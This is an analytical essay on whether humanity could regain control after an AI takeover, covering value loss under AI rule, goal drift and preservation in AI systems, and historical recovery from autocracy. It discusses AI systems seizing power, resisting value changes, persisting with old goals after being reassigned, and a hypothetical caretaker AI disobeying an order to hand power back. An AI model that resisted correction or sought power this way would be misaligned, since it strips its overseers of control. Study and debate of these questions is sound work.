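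The loss from an AI takeover is then the difference in value between the future people would have achieved and the one AI rulers achieve. Suppose the best future anyone could realistically achieve is worth 100. If people would have achieved 80 and AI rulers achieve 2, the loss is 78. If people would have achieved only 8, the loss is 6, although the AI-run future is still worth 2. MacAskill suspects that most of his readers will rank the AI civilisation lower. But he sees no strong reason to think that someone could make that judgment and yet have no hope of judging whether the future would go better under American or Chinese dominance.

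### Fragile values

The best-known argument that an AI-run future would be nearly worthless comes from Yudkowsky's essay "Value is Fragile" (2009). He argues that human values have many parts, and that a future shaped by a mind lacking just one of them might contain almost nothing of worth. In his most famous example, an AI that has every human value except boredom might find the single best experience and replay it forever. *In Praise of Boredom* puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a short list of qualities. Yudkowsky thinks that losing any one of these three would lose most of the expected value of the future.

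A small example shows when this would be true. An AI has 100 units of resources to divide between making experiences pleasant and making them varied. If the value of the result is the sum of the two, every division is worth 100, and an AI that ignores variety does no harm. If the value is the product, the best division is 50 and 50, which gives 2,500. An AI that pursues only pleasantness puts all 100 units into it and gets 100 × 0 = 0. If it were careless and let 10 units go to variety by accident, it would get 900, or 36% of the maximum. So when components multiply, an AI that ignores one of them can produce a worse result if it is efficient than if it is careless. If the AI pursues only something that isn't one of the components, such as paper clips, both the sum and the product are zero.

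Human values probably combine in both ways. Within one life, they often seem to multiply. Someone with good friends, interesting work and plenty of money may still have a poor life if she is severely depressed. Across separate lives, they seem more naturally to add, because a happy planet doesn't become worthless when another planet is dull. An AI civilisation that made different mistakes in different places might therefore keep a good deal of value, while one that made the same mistake everywhere might keep almost none.

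The fragility of value also affects the chance of recovery. The LessWrong entry *complexity of value* quotes Yudkowsky's warning that value, once shattered, would not return, because there would be "nothing left to want to bring it back". If AI subordinated humanity, some people would still want it back but would have no power to restore it.

On this view, human control matters a great deal, because a mind that did not inherit human values in detail is very unlikely to have them by chance. *Complexity of value* argues that this is because intelligence is compatible with almost any goal and human values take a very long description. But the argument is about values, not who holds power. Yudkowsky says we might want to be friends with an alien species that had independently evolved sympathy, boredom and consciousness. An AI with the same qualities might deserve the same welcome. AI systems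 that learn from human writing also seem less likely to lack a human value because someone forgot to write it down, although training could still distort what they learned.

### A narrow target

In two essays in *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) and his coauthor Fin Moorhouse argue that a future run by people could easily lose most of its value too. They call a future "mostly great" if it is at least half as good as the best feasible one, on a scale where extinction is worth zero. The best feasible future is one that is better than all but about 1 in 10,000 of the ways things could go. A future therefore fails to be mostly great if a 50-50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction would be better.

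They then describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, free to live as they like, with no war, a restored natural world and very little animal suffering. Even this could fall far short of the best possible future. Its citizens might own digital minds as property and treat them much worse than they could. Or they might give digital minds the vote and soon be outnumbered, which would be a disaster if distinctively human values matter. They might fill the world with machines that feel only bliss when what matters is friendship and understanding, or make the opposite mistake. The utopia might also be too small. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that people could affect 20 billion galaxies, so if value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of what was possible.

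The paper's simplest model multiplies five factors, each of which takes a random value between 0 and 1. The average future scores about 0.03. Three-quarters of futures score below 0.034, and only one in a thousand scores above about 0.48. The model assumes that the factors are independent, which makes great futures look rarer than they may be. If all five always had the same value, the average would be about 0.17, and 13% of futures would score above 0.5 instead of fewer than 0.1%. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably be wiser than average about other things, so the true figures may lie between these two cases.

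MacAskill and Moorhouse find that most views on which value has a ceiling are still demanding, even if the common-sense utopia comes close to that ceiling. If good and bad things count separately, each up to the same ceiling, a civilisation spread over 10²² stars falls below half the possible value when one part in 10²² of it is bad, because that adds up to a whole star system of misery. If bad things are subtracted from good ones before the ceiling is applied, the view becomes easygoing but has a strange result. A universe where vast amounts of happiness and misery exactly cancel out would be no better than extinction, yet adding one pleasant solar system would make it nearly perfect.

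The demanding views also have the strange implication that a 60% chance of the best feasible future, with a 40% chance of extinction, would be better than a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this, but point out that taking such a gamble with other people's lives might still be wrong. A reader who finds the gamble absurd has some reason to reject the narrow target.

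If only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, human control is far from enough to secure one of them. MacAskill estimates that if humanity avoids extinction and permanent disempowerment, the expected value of the future is 5–10% of the best feasible, up from under 1% in his earlier book. Suppose the future would achieve 8% of the best feasible value under human control and 2% under AI rule. Regaining control would then add 6 percentage points, while using it as well as possible would add another 92. Control would still be worth having, mainly because people might learn to use it better.

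### A comfortable life on a tiny share

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Vladimir Nesov writes that if AI development continues on its current path and soon produces AGI, people will probably survive and live well but permanently own almost nothing of the reachable universe. His rough odds are 20% for extinction, 2% for people getting a significant part of the universe, and 1% for a future warped in ways people would not have wanted. That leaves about 77% for comfortable disempowerment.

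Nesov expects that superintelligent AI would not mistreat people, because it would have no use for them. Farmers keep chickens in misery because this makes meat cheap, and conquerors have abused whole populations to extract labour from them. An AI that could do everything better than people could would gain nothing by exploiting them in these ways. If it decided to keep people, giving them a good life would take only slightly more resources than giving them a bad one. This reverses the argument from trade, in which people are safe because they are useful.

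The AI would still need some reason to keep people. Nesov thinks slight concern would be enough, and that training on human text might produce it. By comparison, he thinks most people would not let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it took almost no resources and carried no risk.

People could not win back a larger share later, because matter, unlike knowledge, cannot belong to everyone at once. The AI civilisation would claim the reachable galaxies, which Nesov puts at about 4 billion. People would have nothing to sell it, since it would already have every useful technology, and they would be far too weak to take anything by force. They also could not catch up by improving their own minds, because a small amount of matter can support only a limited amount of thinking. The small share would also limit how long people and their societies could last as the universe's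 resources ran out in the very distant future. If the AIs prevented their own values from drifting, nothing would change the allocation. In the two-rate model, the recovery rate for control would be practically zero, even though people's welfare was secure.

Humanity would therefore have to get more before AI has an overwhelming advantage, which is why Nesov supports a long pause on AI development. He thinks even a thousand years' delay would matter far less than a permanent loss, much as Bostrom argues about delays in settling space.

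One commenter on the essay objected that Nesov's outcome depends on a "very fragile equilibrium", because AIs that valued people a little less would use the resources for something else and let people die out, while AIs that valued people a little more would share power. The second claim seems doubtful. Suppose keeping everyone comfortable takes a billionth of the AIs' resources. AIs willing to devote anywhere from a billionth to a hundredth of their resources to people would keep them alive and still have at least 99% for themselves, so their concern could vary ten-million-fold without changing the basic outcome.

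The first half is more worrying, because if the AIs' concern fell too low, people would not come back even if it later recovered. Even a one-in-10,000 chance of such a fall every million years would add up to about 10% over a billion years and 63% over ten billion.

Another commenter repeated Yudkowsky's analogy that if AIs surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight might be as small a loss to them as a couple of dollars is to a billionaire, and billionaires do not hand everyone a couple of dollars. Nesov replied that billionaires face far more requests of that size than they could afford, whereas there is only one humanity. He has a harder time with the question of when the AIs would be generous. The Earth's matter would be most useful to them at the start, because the expansion of the universe carries another galaxy out of reach every few years. Nesov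 concedes that a stingy enough AI could let everyone now alive die and later recreate humanity from genetic data and the internet's archives, which would still preserve what he calls the future of humanity.

How bad the comfortable outcome would be depends on the dispute about the narrow target. If the common-sense utopia is nearly as good as a future can get, people would already have most of what matters, and regaining control would add little. But if value grows with resources, a share of one galaxy out of 4 billion is a negligible part of what the future could be worth, and almost all of the rest depends on what the AIs do with the other galaxies.

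### Whether human rulers would do better

AIs that controlled the future might do something worthwhile with it. In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked whether people could be glad to see an AI flourish on its own terms, even if it did not share their aims. He separated the question of whether the AI's own experiences matter, so that hurting it would be wrong, from the question of whether it would be a good successor, meaning that it would be good for the AI to control the future. An AI might suffer terribly if people shut it down, yet plan only to turn the galaxy into paper clips. Sympathy for an AI is therefore not enough reason to leave it in power. But if some unaligned AIs would be good successors, taking power back from one of them might make the long-run future worse.

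How much value would be lost under AI rule also depends on who would rule otherwise. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, first published in early 2025, Tom Davidson compares an AI that seizes the world with a person, or a small group, who uses AI to do it. He starts with the average AI and the average human, and expects the AI to meet human moral standards better. Evolution often favoured people who were selfish when they could get away with it, and ordinary life still often rewards them. Developers try to reward AI systems only for good behaviour, and they can watch a system far more closely than a society can watch its members.

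However, the average AI or human doesn't take over the world, so Davidson asks what one that had done so would be like. At first this seems to count against AI. People know roughly how much human values vary, but an AI's values might be almost anything, so the worst AIs might be much worse than the worst people. If only those with very bad values seized power, an AI that did so would probably be worse than a human who did.

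Davidson thinks this picture is misleading. Whether an AI seizes power depends mostly on whether it respects the law and accepts correction, and only partly on how good its long-term goals are. A takeover would show that developers had failed to make the AI cooperative, but it would be weaker evidence that they had failed to give it decent goals. By contrast, a human who took over the world would probably be unusually self-obsessed and ruthless, and people can also be vengeful or sadistic.

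Some invented figures illustrate how much this selection could matter. Suppose 1% of people are ruthless, and a ruthless person is 200 times as likely as anyone else to seize power if given the chance. About two-thirds of the people who seized power would then be ruthless. Suppose also that 10% of possible AI systems have terrible goals, but that such goals only double the chance that a system seizes power. About 18% of the AIs that seized power would then have terrible goals, even though terrible goals were ten times as common among AIs as ruthlessness was among people. If terrible goals instead made an AI 50 times as likely to seize power, the figure would be 85%, and a human takeover would look safer than an AI takeover.

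Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, but he gives a serious reason for doubt. He bases his opinion of AI values on systems that developers trained largely to be helpful, honest and harmless. Future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward success, such as writing software, and might come to care about tidy code and finishing on time. Rulers with such drives would not be cruel, but they might use much of the universe for things of no value to anyone. A human dictator would probably at least want friendship, pleasure and games to exist, and might behave better once nobody could threaten him.

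Davidson's comparison leaves out government by a broad range of people. His argument gives subordinate people a reason not to help a would-be dictator overthrow AI rulers, even though a human would then be in charge, but it gives them much less reason to prefer AI rule to democracy.

### Whether reflection would bring values together

The rulers' starting values may matter less than they seem to, if any intelligent mind that thought for long enough would reach similar conclusions. MacAskill and Moorhouse found that a surprising number of people who read their drafts believed something like this. If it is true, even a dictator might work out what is valuable and pursue it.

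There are some reasons for hope. Many moral disagreements rest on disagreements about facts, which superintelligent advisers could help to settle. Very rich people and AI systems might also run out of selfish things to buy and spend the rest of their money on doing good. But some selfish wishes have no limit, such as the wish to own more galaxies than a rival. The world's billionaires hold about $16 trillion and could expect to earn around $800 billion a year from it, but they give away only about $50 billion a year.

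Moral agreement today is also weak evidence of agreement later. People with different values all want health and education because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has them, someone who values only pleasure and someone who values achievement will want quite different worlds. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions, who are still close after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

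Their main argument against convergence applies whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, the truth may be so alien that people who learned it would not want to act on it. If learning it would automatically motivate them, they might prefer not to find out. If there are no such truths, little would lead different minds to the same values. Even two people who wanted to maximise pleasure would have to agree on exactly which experiences were best, out of a vast range that nobody has ever had.

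MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore compare three possibilities. Minds with different preferences might hardly converge at all, people might converge with one another but not with AIs, or a good share of people, aliens and AIs might all converge. They think convergence among people but not with AIs is less plausible than many assume, because shared human preferences are too vague to guide everyone to a tiny target. If anything did guide everyone there, it would probably be a feature of the world that AIs could recognise too.

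Yet the second possibility gives the strongest reason to want human control. If hardly anyone converges, a human ruler may be almost as bad as an AI by another person's standards. If most minds converge, the rulers need to reflect and be willing to act on what they find, but they don't need to be human. The case against the second possibility, though, relies on only a narrow range of futures being close to ideal. If a common-sense utopia would be nearly ideal, people wouldn't need to agree on every detail. Their shared liking for freedom, friendship and happiness might be enough, and an AI that lacked it could still cause the future to lose most of its value.

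A good future might not require most minds to agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if few possible futures would be mostly great, the most likely way to reach one is for a minority to find the right values and bargain with everyone else. One group might want a pleasant life in the Milky Way while another wanted to fill the other galaxies with as much happiness as possible, and both could have nearly everything they wanted. The bargain fails if both want every galaxy for different purposes. It could also turn into extortion, with one side threatening to create things the other hates. If carrying out such threats used 1% of all resources, and bad things counted a hundred times as much as good ones, the whole future would be worse than nothing.

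This approach requires power to be spread widely enough for those with good values to hold some of it, but it doesn't require people to rule over AI systems. Nesov's future would divide the galaxies much as the successful bargain would, with people living comfortably in a small part of them, but people would have no say in what happened to the rest.

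## Whether AI rulers would keep the same goals

Humanity's chance of recovering from AI rule depends partly on whether the rulers' goals change. Rulers that always want power will never hand it back. If their goals drift, they might one day give people control, but they might also stop bothering to keep people alive. Some of the hopeful arguments also depend on stable goals. For example, a caretaker AI that promised to leave after a century must still want to leave then.

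Nobody has observed an AI system for a century, so the evidence comes from much shorter experiments. Many of them test AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks on their own.

### Drift during long tasks

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each model had a standing instruction either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. For 30 trading quarters, the model then received news stories about more successful rivals and emails from unhappy stakeholders, which pushed it towards the other goal but contained no order to switch. The researchers measured drift as the fall in the share of its budget that the model put into stocks that suited its assigned goal, compared with its share without this pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% counts as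 a drift of 0.2.

Models told simply to maximise profit drifted by 0.51 to 0.93, and those told simply to cut emissions drifted by 0.25 to 0.37. Telling a model that its assigned goal was its only goal reduced the drift considerably. Messages worked best when they appealed to the model's training to be helpful, harmless and honest, for instance by saying that higher profits would help pension funds.

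In a harder version, the model had to pursue the other goal for up to 64 quarters and then return to its main one. Three of the four models drifted substantially, often because they failed to sell stocks they had bought earlier. The fourth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never drifted in its new investments in 240 runs. Arike and colleagues suspect that the models were mostly imitating their own past behaviour. When they replaced the temporary phase with a single meaningless message of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they filled it with examples of the model answering in gibberish, drift increased with the number of examples. They call this evidence suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

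Newer models drifted much less. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the 30-quarter test and found almost no drift in any model except GPT-4o mini, which was also in the earlier study. But when a newer model took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal, it often continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted this consistently across the different versions of the test.

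Menon and colleagues also found that past behaviour can keep a model pursuing an old goal. They had models maximise profit for 15 quarters, then changed the standing instruction to tell them to minimise emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. If AI rulers behaved like the latter two, they might keep pursuing an old goal even after someone with the authority to change their orders had done so.

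Goal drift remains a recognised problem. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a remedy in which a separate agent learns to supervise the working models and steer them back to their task.

The drift in these experiments was temporary. The models' weights never changed, so an institution could remove this kind of drift with almost no effort by restarting its AI systems from the original versions.

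### Changes through training

Training can change a model more permanently, and in ways that its trainers did not expect. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without mentioning them. The resulting model gave harmful answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant it was, as well as how to write insecure code.

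An AI government could make a similar mistake. If it trained its customs officers to deceive smugglers, and they became more willing to deceive and harm everyone, the government would have changed how it treats people without deciding to.

Goals can also pass from one model to another through seemingly unrelated data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. After they trained a copy of the original model on these numbers, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from about 12%. The effect disappeared when the two models came from different base models. This could help AI rulers pass their goals on to successors built from the same base model. It could also spread a flaw to all of those successors, and inspecting the training data might not reveal it.

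All this assumes that a model has definite goals to keep or lose. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and found that larger models' choices came closer to fitting a single ranking. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) summarises other studies, which suggest that leading models share some core values but apply them inconsistently in different contexts. These findings are compatible, since a model can rank outcomes consistently in a survey and still act differently when given a task. Researchers have also found that models sometimes resist attempts to change their values.

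### From present systems to AI rulers

These experiments show that goals can shift easily, sometimes without anyone intending it. They do not show that an AI ruler's goals would shift, because researchers chose the instructions, pressures and training data, and the models were not maintaining themselves. A ruler that wanted to stay the same could test every update, keep its old versions and refuse training that looked risky. But if its tests missed a change in its goals, nobody outside would correct it.

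In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Brian Tomasik gives reasons to expect that goals will be preserved and reasons to expect that they won't. An AI with a goal usually has a strong reason to protect it. In an example Tomasik takes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, an agent that loves books would go to great lengths to stop an arsonist from making it love burning them. Goals may also become stable by chance. Tomasik compares them to a golf ball that rolls around at random until it falls into a hole, where it stays unless something knocks it out.

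On the other hand, software is much easier to edit than a brain, so the goals of AI rulers could drift faster than human values do unless someone made a determined effort to preserve them. A government of many AI systems might also have no single goal to preserve, and its behaviour would shift with the balance among its members.

Self-improvement could also change an AI's goals. Tomasik quotes Yudkowsky's argument that an AI with some independent chance of corrupting its goals at every self-modification is practically certain to do so over a billion modifications. If the chance is one in a million each time, the AI has about a 37% chance of keeping its goals through a million modifications and essentially no chance of keeping them through a billion. A 90% chance of keeping them through a billion would require a risk of about one in ten billion per modification. Yudkowsky's solution is an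 AI that proves each change correct before making it. Tomasik doubts that this would be possible for systems like today's, which even their makers often cannot interpret.

But a ruler might not need a billion modifications. At the same one-in-a-million risk per modification, a ruler that changed itself a thousand times and then stopped would have a 0.1% chance of losing its goals. Whether it could safely stop would depend mainly on whether it had rivals.

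Tomasik leans towards thinking that preserving goals is hard, but considers the question very unclear. Even if a civilisation eventually fixed its goals, he thinks they might first drift until they were almost completely alien to people today. He imagines a mammal 50 million years ago that notices its ancestors' tails getting longer and predicts that tails will grow forever. People who expect the recent trend towards compassion to continue may be making the same mistake.

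It would be particularly bad for people under AI rule if the rulers started with some human values, lost them over thousands of years, and only then learned to stop their goals from changing. In the two-rate model, recovery through drift could happen only in the early period, before the rulers learned to preserve their goals.

### Whether competition would keep changing values

Rivals could force an AI to keep changing. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Farming may be an early example. The first farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people per acre, so farmers usually won fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. Assadi suggests competition could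 likewise change digital minds, which would be easy to copy and modify. They might come to care more about their work and lose traits that did not help them do it.

A strong reply to this is that an AI can postpone acting on its values. An AI that cares about art can see that spending its resources on art now will leave it weaker than its rivals. It can therefore behave exactly like a rival that cares only about power, and make art once it is safe. If every capable agent does this, competition decides who wins but no longer changes what anyone values.

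However, the AI that makes the art will be a distant successor of the one that postponed it, perhaps thousands of redesigns later. Postponing works only if an AI can make its successors keep its goals. An AI that would accept any goals in its successors, as long as they are powerful, can skip checking their goals and try riskier designs.

Checking successors could decide which AI power prevails, even if it slowed growth only slightly. Suppose two AI powers start out equal, but one carefully checks its successors and grows by 4% a year while the other grows by 5%. After a century the careful power has 28% of their combined resources, and after five centuries it has less than 1%. But if they have claimed all the available territory after a century, and territory is easy to defend, the careful power can keep its 28%. So a temporary race could leave several sets of values in existence, whereas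 an endless one might leave only those that spread fastest.

Even a perfect way of binding successors might not protect every value. An AI whose only goal is to spread could burn most of each galaxy it reaches to get to the next one slightly sooner. A rival whose goal is to use the galaxies could not copy this strategy without destroying what it was competing for.

Assadi identifies three things that could prevent an evolutionary future, meaning one decided by competition: a world government, strong coordination among several powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without them, the chance that none of them comes about is a rough lower limit on its probability. Suppose a world government has a 50% chance, coordination has a 50% chance if there is no world government, and a strong defensive advantage has a 60% chance if there is neither. The chance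 of getting none of them is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 10%. Someone who thinks competition will almost certainly not shape the future has to be very confident in at least one of the three.

AI powers might find it easier to coordinate than countries do. Assadi points out that countries often fail to reach agreements that would benefit them all, because they cannot make binding promises or safely reveal how strong they are. Better ways of verifying claims might help with both problems. Two AI powers could then agree to each check their own successors, so that neither would fall behind the other by checking.

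In their paper for Forethought, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that values might even stabilise without much deliberate effort. This could happen if technology stopped advancing, people stopped ageing, and anyone could easily give an AI any goal, provided that an AI's final goals didn't affect how well it competed. The last condition is disputed. Assadi also gives a reason to doubt that an end to technological progress would help. Rapid change keeps altering which practices are advantageous, so selection rarely has time to eliminate the others, but it would have time once technology stopped changing. Technological maturity would therefore probably make a single ruler more stable, but if several rulers were competing, it might give selection time to eliminate the less advantageous practices.

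Christiano (2014) argued that machines could share their owners' values more closely than children or employees do, so someone who owns 10% of the world's wealth might keep 10% of the influence as the economy grows. Tomasik replies that some investments do better than others, that revolutions and wars redistribute property, and that coalitions may form against whoever is strongest. Christiano agreed that his argument implied only that shares would stay the same on average. Someone with a 10% share could then have a 90% chance of ending up with nothing and a 10% chance of owning everything.

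### Whether drift would favour people

If the AI rulers' goals did drift, people would regain control only if the rulers came to want that or became too divided to prevent it. Random drift doesn't favour either outcome. Only a tiny fraction of the goals an AI could come to have involve human self-government.

Even if only the rulers' concern for people changed, random drift would often end badly. In a simple model, their concern is measured on a scale from 0, at which they let people die out, to 10, at which they hand back control. Each century it moves up or down by one point with equal probability. People then have a 10% chance of regaining control before they die out if concern starts at 1, and a 50% chance if it starts at 5. When rises and falls are equally likely, the chance is always the starting level divided by the upper limit. If concern rises 55% of the time instead, the chances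 become 21% and 73%. If it rises only 45% of the time, they fall to 3% and 27%. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how much the rulers care about people at the start and on any small but steady tendency for that concern to rise or fall.

Anyone hoping for recovery through drift therefore needs a reason to expect change in the right direction. Training might provide one. Saebo and colleagues told coding agents to favour one value over another, such as keeping users' personal data intact instead of making it anonymous. Each agent then carried out twelve programming tasks, in some runs with comments in the code that argued for the opposite choice. GPT-5 mini followed the instruction to keep the data intact when there were no such comments, but broke it nearly every time when there were. It hardly ever broke the reverse instruction, to protect privacy, even when comments argued against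 it. In another test, GPT-5 mini was told to skip a security check to save time. It obeyed at first, but by the ninth task it was restoring the check in every run. Saebo and colleagues conclude that agents drift mostly towards values they already hold strongly. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception, drifting away from privacy when comments argued for making better use of the data.

If AI rulers had learned to value self-government, people might appeal to this value to gradually win them over. But the values in the experiment could also make recovery harder. A caretaker AI ordered to hand back power might repeatedly encounter arguments that doing so would be unsafe, and if it valued security strongly, it could disobey.

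Competition might also improve values. Beren Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, points out that harsh competition produced humans, along with affection, curiosity and anger at cheats. Groups that cooperate often defeat individuals who don't, so competing AI systems might also develop something like kindness or justice. Competition also doesn't have to make all competitors the same. When one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, which is one reason the ocean contains many kinds of plankton.

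Millidge thinks these values emerge only among agents that have roughly equal power, opportunities for mutual gain, and a memory of how others have behaved. The agents also need limits on their ability to calculate, because an agent that could work out exactly when cheating would benefit it might have no use for a general rule against it. Millidge acknowledges that AI systems may not meet all these conditions. Some might be far more powerful than others, and they might read one another's minds or merge instead of trading.

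A larger problem for recovery is that people under AI rule would not meet the first condition. As with law, AI systems might have good reasons to be fair to one another but not to people. Kindness that evolved among equals can extend to others, as many people's concern for animals shows, but people have rarely given animals a say in how they live. This kind of drift is therefore more likely to lead AI rulers to treat people well than to give them back control.

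Reflection is a third thing that could push the rulers' goals in a particular direction, if minds that thought for long enough would reach similar conclusions. But agreeing about what makes a life good would not by itself give the rulers a reason to return power to humans.

### What would settle the question

In a more direct test, AI systems with every reason to preserve their goals would train their own successors for many generations without human corrections. Researchers would compare each generation with the first. If the changes shrank quickly enough for their total to level off, that would be good evidence that AI rulers could keep their goals. If the changes stayed the same size, that would be evidence of lasting drift. The total distance from the original goals would then help show whether they were drifting in a consistent direction. After 100 generations, random steps of equal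 size would typically leave the goals about 10 steps from where they started, while steps in a constant direction would leave them 100 steps away.

Researchers could run the same test on systems that started with very different goals. It would strongly support the view that drift favours people if most of these systems came to accept human decisions they disagreed with. Evidence against that view would be the systems' goals changing in many different directions, or converging on goals in which people played no part.

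Another test would measure how much of a disadvantage AI systems face when they preserve their goals. Some systems would check that their successors shared their goals, while others would design the most capable successors they could. If the first group kept up, a ruler could plausibly keep its goals and still compete. If it fell steadily behind, any ruler with rivals would be under pressure to let its goals change.

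These experiments would still cover years instead of millennia, and researchers would have to keep the ability to stop them. An AI that knew it could be stopped might preserve its goals, or seem to care about people, only because it expected someone to intervene if it didn't, and an AI ruler without rivals would not have that reason.

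## What history shows about recovery from long domination

For most of recorded history, people have lived under rulers they could not vote out. This record covers far more time than any experiment on AI systems, and it can help us understand how such rule ended and what survived in the people who had lived under it. But AI rulers would differ from past rulers in ways that limit the comparison.

### How often people got out

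*New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) identifies 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. It defines a regime by the rules for who can lead and who can influence the leader, so a regime can outlive its leader and one autocracy can replace another. Only about 45% of leadership changes ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that ended gave way to a new autocracy. In Iran, for example, protests drove out the shah in 1979, and a government of clerics replaced him. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy.

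These figures give a rough upper limit on the rate at which people regain control. The data cover 4,587 years of autocratic rule, counting each country separately. Even if all 280 regimes had ended by 2010, the chance of a regime ending would have been about 6% a year. Fewer than half the endings brought democracy, so the chance of democracy was below about 3% a year. At a constant 3%, about 5% of countries would still be autocracies after a century. But the rate probably varies a lot. In preliminary results, Geddes and her colleagues found democracy less likely to follow when the dictator had wide personal power, or when the regime fell to force or violence.

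Recovery looks much more common in research on countries that have only recently become less democratic. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) uses democracy ratings from the V-Dem Institute to study "autocratisation", a substantial and sustained decline in democracy. It identifies 98 cases between 1900 and 2022 in which a country soon became more democratic again, partly in reaction to the decline. V-Dem researchers now call these reversals "U-turns". U-turns followed 48% of all declines, and 70% of those in the last thirty years. In 93% of U-turns, the country returned to roughly its earlier level of democracy or surpassed it. A later count, through 2023, puts the share of all declines that were reversed at 52%.

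Even a complete loss of democracy did not rule out a U-turn. Of the 44 U-turns that began in democracies, 39 involved a breakdown of democracy, and almost all of those countries became democracies again. But the average turnaround came only about five years after the decline began, and the definition excludes countries that took much longer. Jerry Rawlings took power in Ghana in a coup on 31 December 1981 and ruled for over a decade. Nord and colleagues don't count the democratisation that started in 1992 as a U-turn, because by then his government had reshaped the country's institutions. The 48% figure therefore describes people's chances soon after they begin to lose control, and is weak evidence about their chances after a century.

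Many U-turns also don't last. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) points out that in 36 of the 68 U-turns in V-Dem's data, the country was not a democracy at either the start or the end. Among countries that did return to democracy, it finds that about 82% of reversals before 1994 lasted at least five years, compared with about 10% of later ones. These percentages don't quite match the paper's case counts, but the fall is too large for this to matter much. Only two of the later cases, Mali and Malawi, reached five years, and both had stopped being democracies by the sixth.

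Bianchi and colleagues blame this partly on what autocrats leave behind. In Poland, the Law and Justice party filled the Constitutional Tribunal with loyalists, who obstructed the next government's attempts to make the media independent. New leaders may also like the powers they inherit. Hakainde Hichilema, whom Zambia's previous government had jailed, won the presidency in 2021 on a promise to restore democracy, but his government later stopped opposition parties from organising. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) counts ten U-turns among the 18 countries now becoming more democratic, but it also cites Zambia as a warning of how fragile U-turns can be. If recovery has to last, many U-turns don't qualify, because autocratic rule later resumes.

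### Deaths, outsiders and strikes

Bryan Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes were bound to be short-lived or the world was just lucky. In extracts from a book chapter published on Econlib (2005), he argues that such regimes need successors who still believe in the system but have to expose them to free neighbours to avoid falling behind. Caplan therefore most fears technology that solves the succession problem and political change that leads to a world government.

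His own examples show that a ruler's death can improve people's lives without returning power to them. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its citizens after Stalin died in 1953, but the Communist Party stayed in power for another 38 years. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let people resume fairly normal lives, but the Chinese Communist Party still rules.

Statistics on dictators support this distinction. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. A year later, the regime was still in power in 87% of cases, compared with 43% after dictators lost power in other ways, such as coups and civil wars. They therefore conclude in *When Dictators Die* (2016) that the advanced age of many dictators then in power offers little hope for democracy. A researcher told Meduza (2023) that even dictatorships built around one person survive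 the death of a leader who has ruled for twenty years about 80% of the time. Part of the gap between deaths and coups arises because a dictator must be fairly secure to stay in office until death, and because many coups are attempts to end the regime.

There is more disagreement about what would happen if dictators never aged. According to 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, Caplan thinks there is an 80% chance that an ageless Stalin would still be ruling Russia. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, disagreed in an interview for 80,000 Hours. He used data on political leaders to estimate how their risk of losing power changes with age. The risk is high at first, falls as they get rid of competitors, then rises slowly, partly because they age. He expects that ending ageing would add four years to a dictator's rule of roughly twelve, since most dictators lose power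 to people close to them long before old age would end their rule.

An average can hide rare cases that matter more. Suppose 2% of dictators could rule for a thousand years if they didn't age. We could not tell this from data on rulers who all aged. *When Dictators Die* counted 55 dictators in 2016, and there would be about a two-in-three chance that at least one of them could rule that long without ageing. Sandberg's estimate is good evidence that ageing isn't what usually ends a dictator's rule, but much weaker evidence about the longest a dictator could rule.

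Outsiders ended Nazi rule by defeating Germany in war, and they also ended the partition of Poland. Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the country in three stages from 1772 to 1795. Polish uprisings in 1830 and 1863 failed. Poland returned as an independent state in 1918, after 123 years, because all three empires collapsed during or just after the First World War. Poles had kept up a national movement that was ready to use this opportunity, but they could not have created the opportunity alone.

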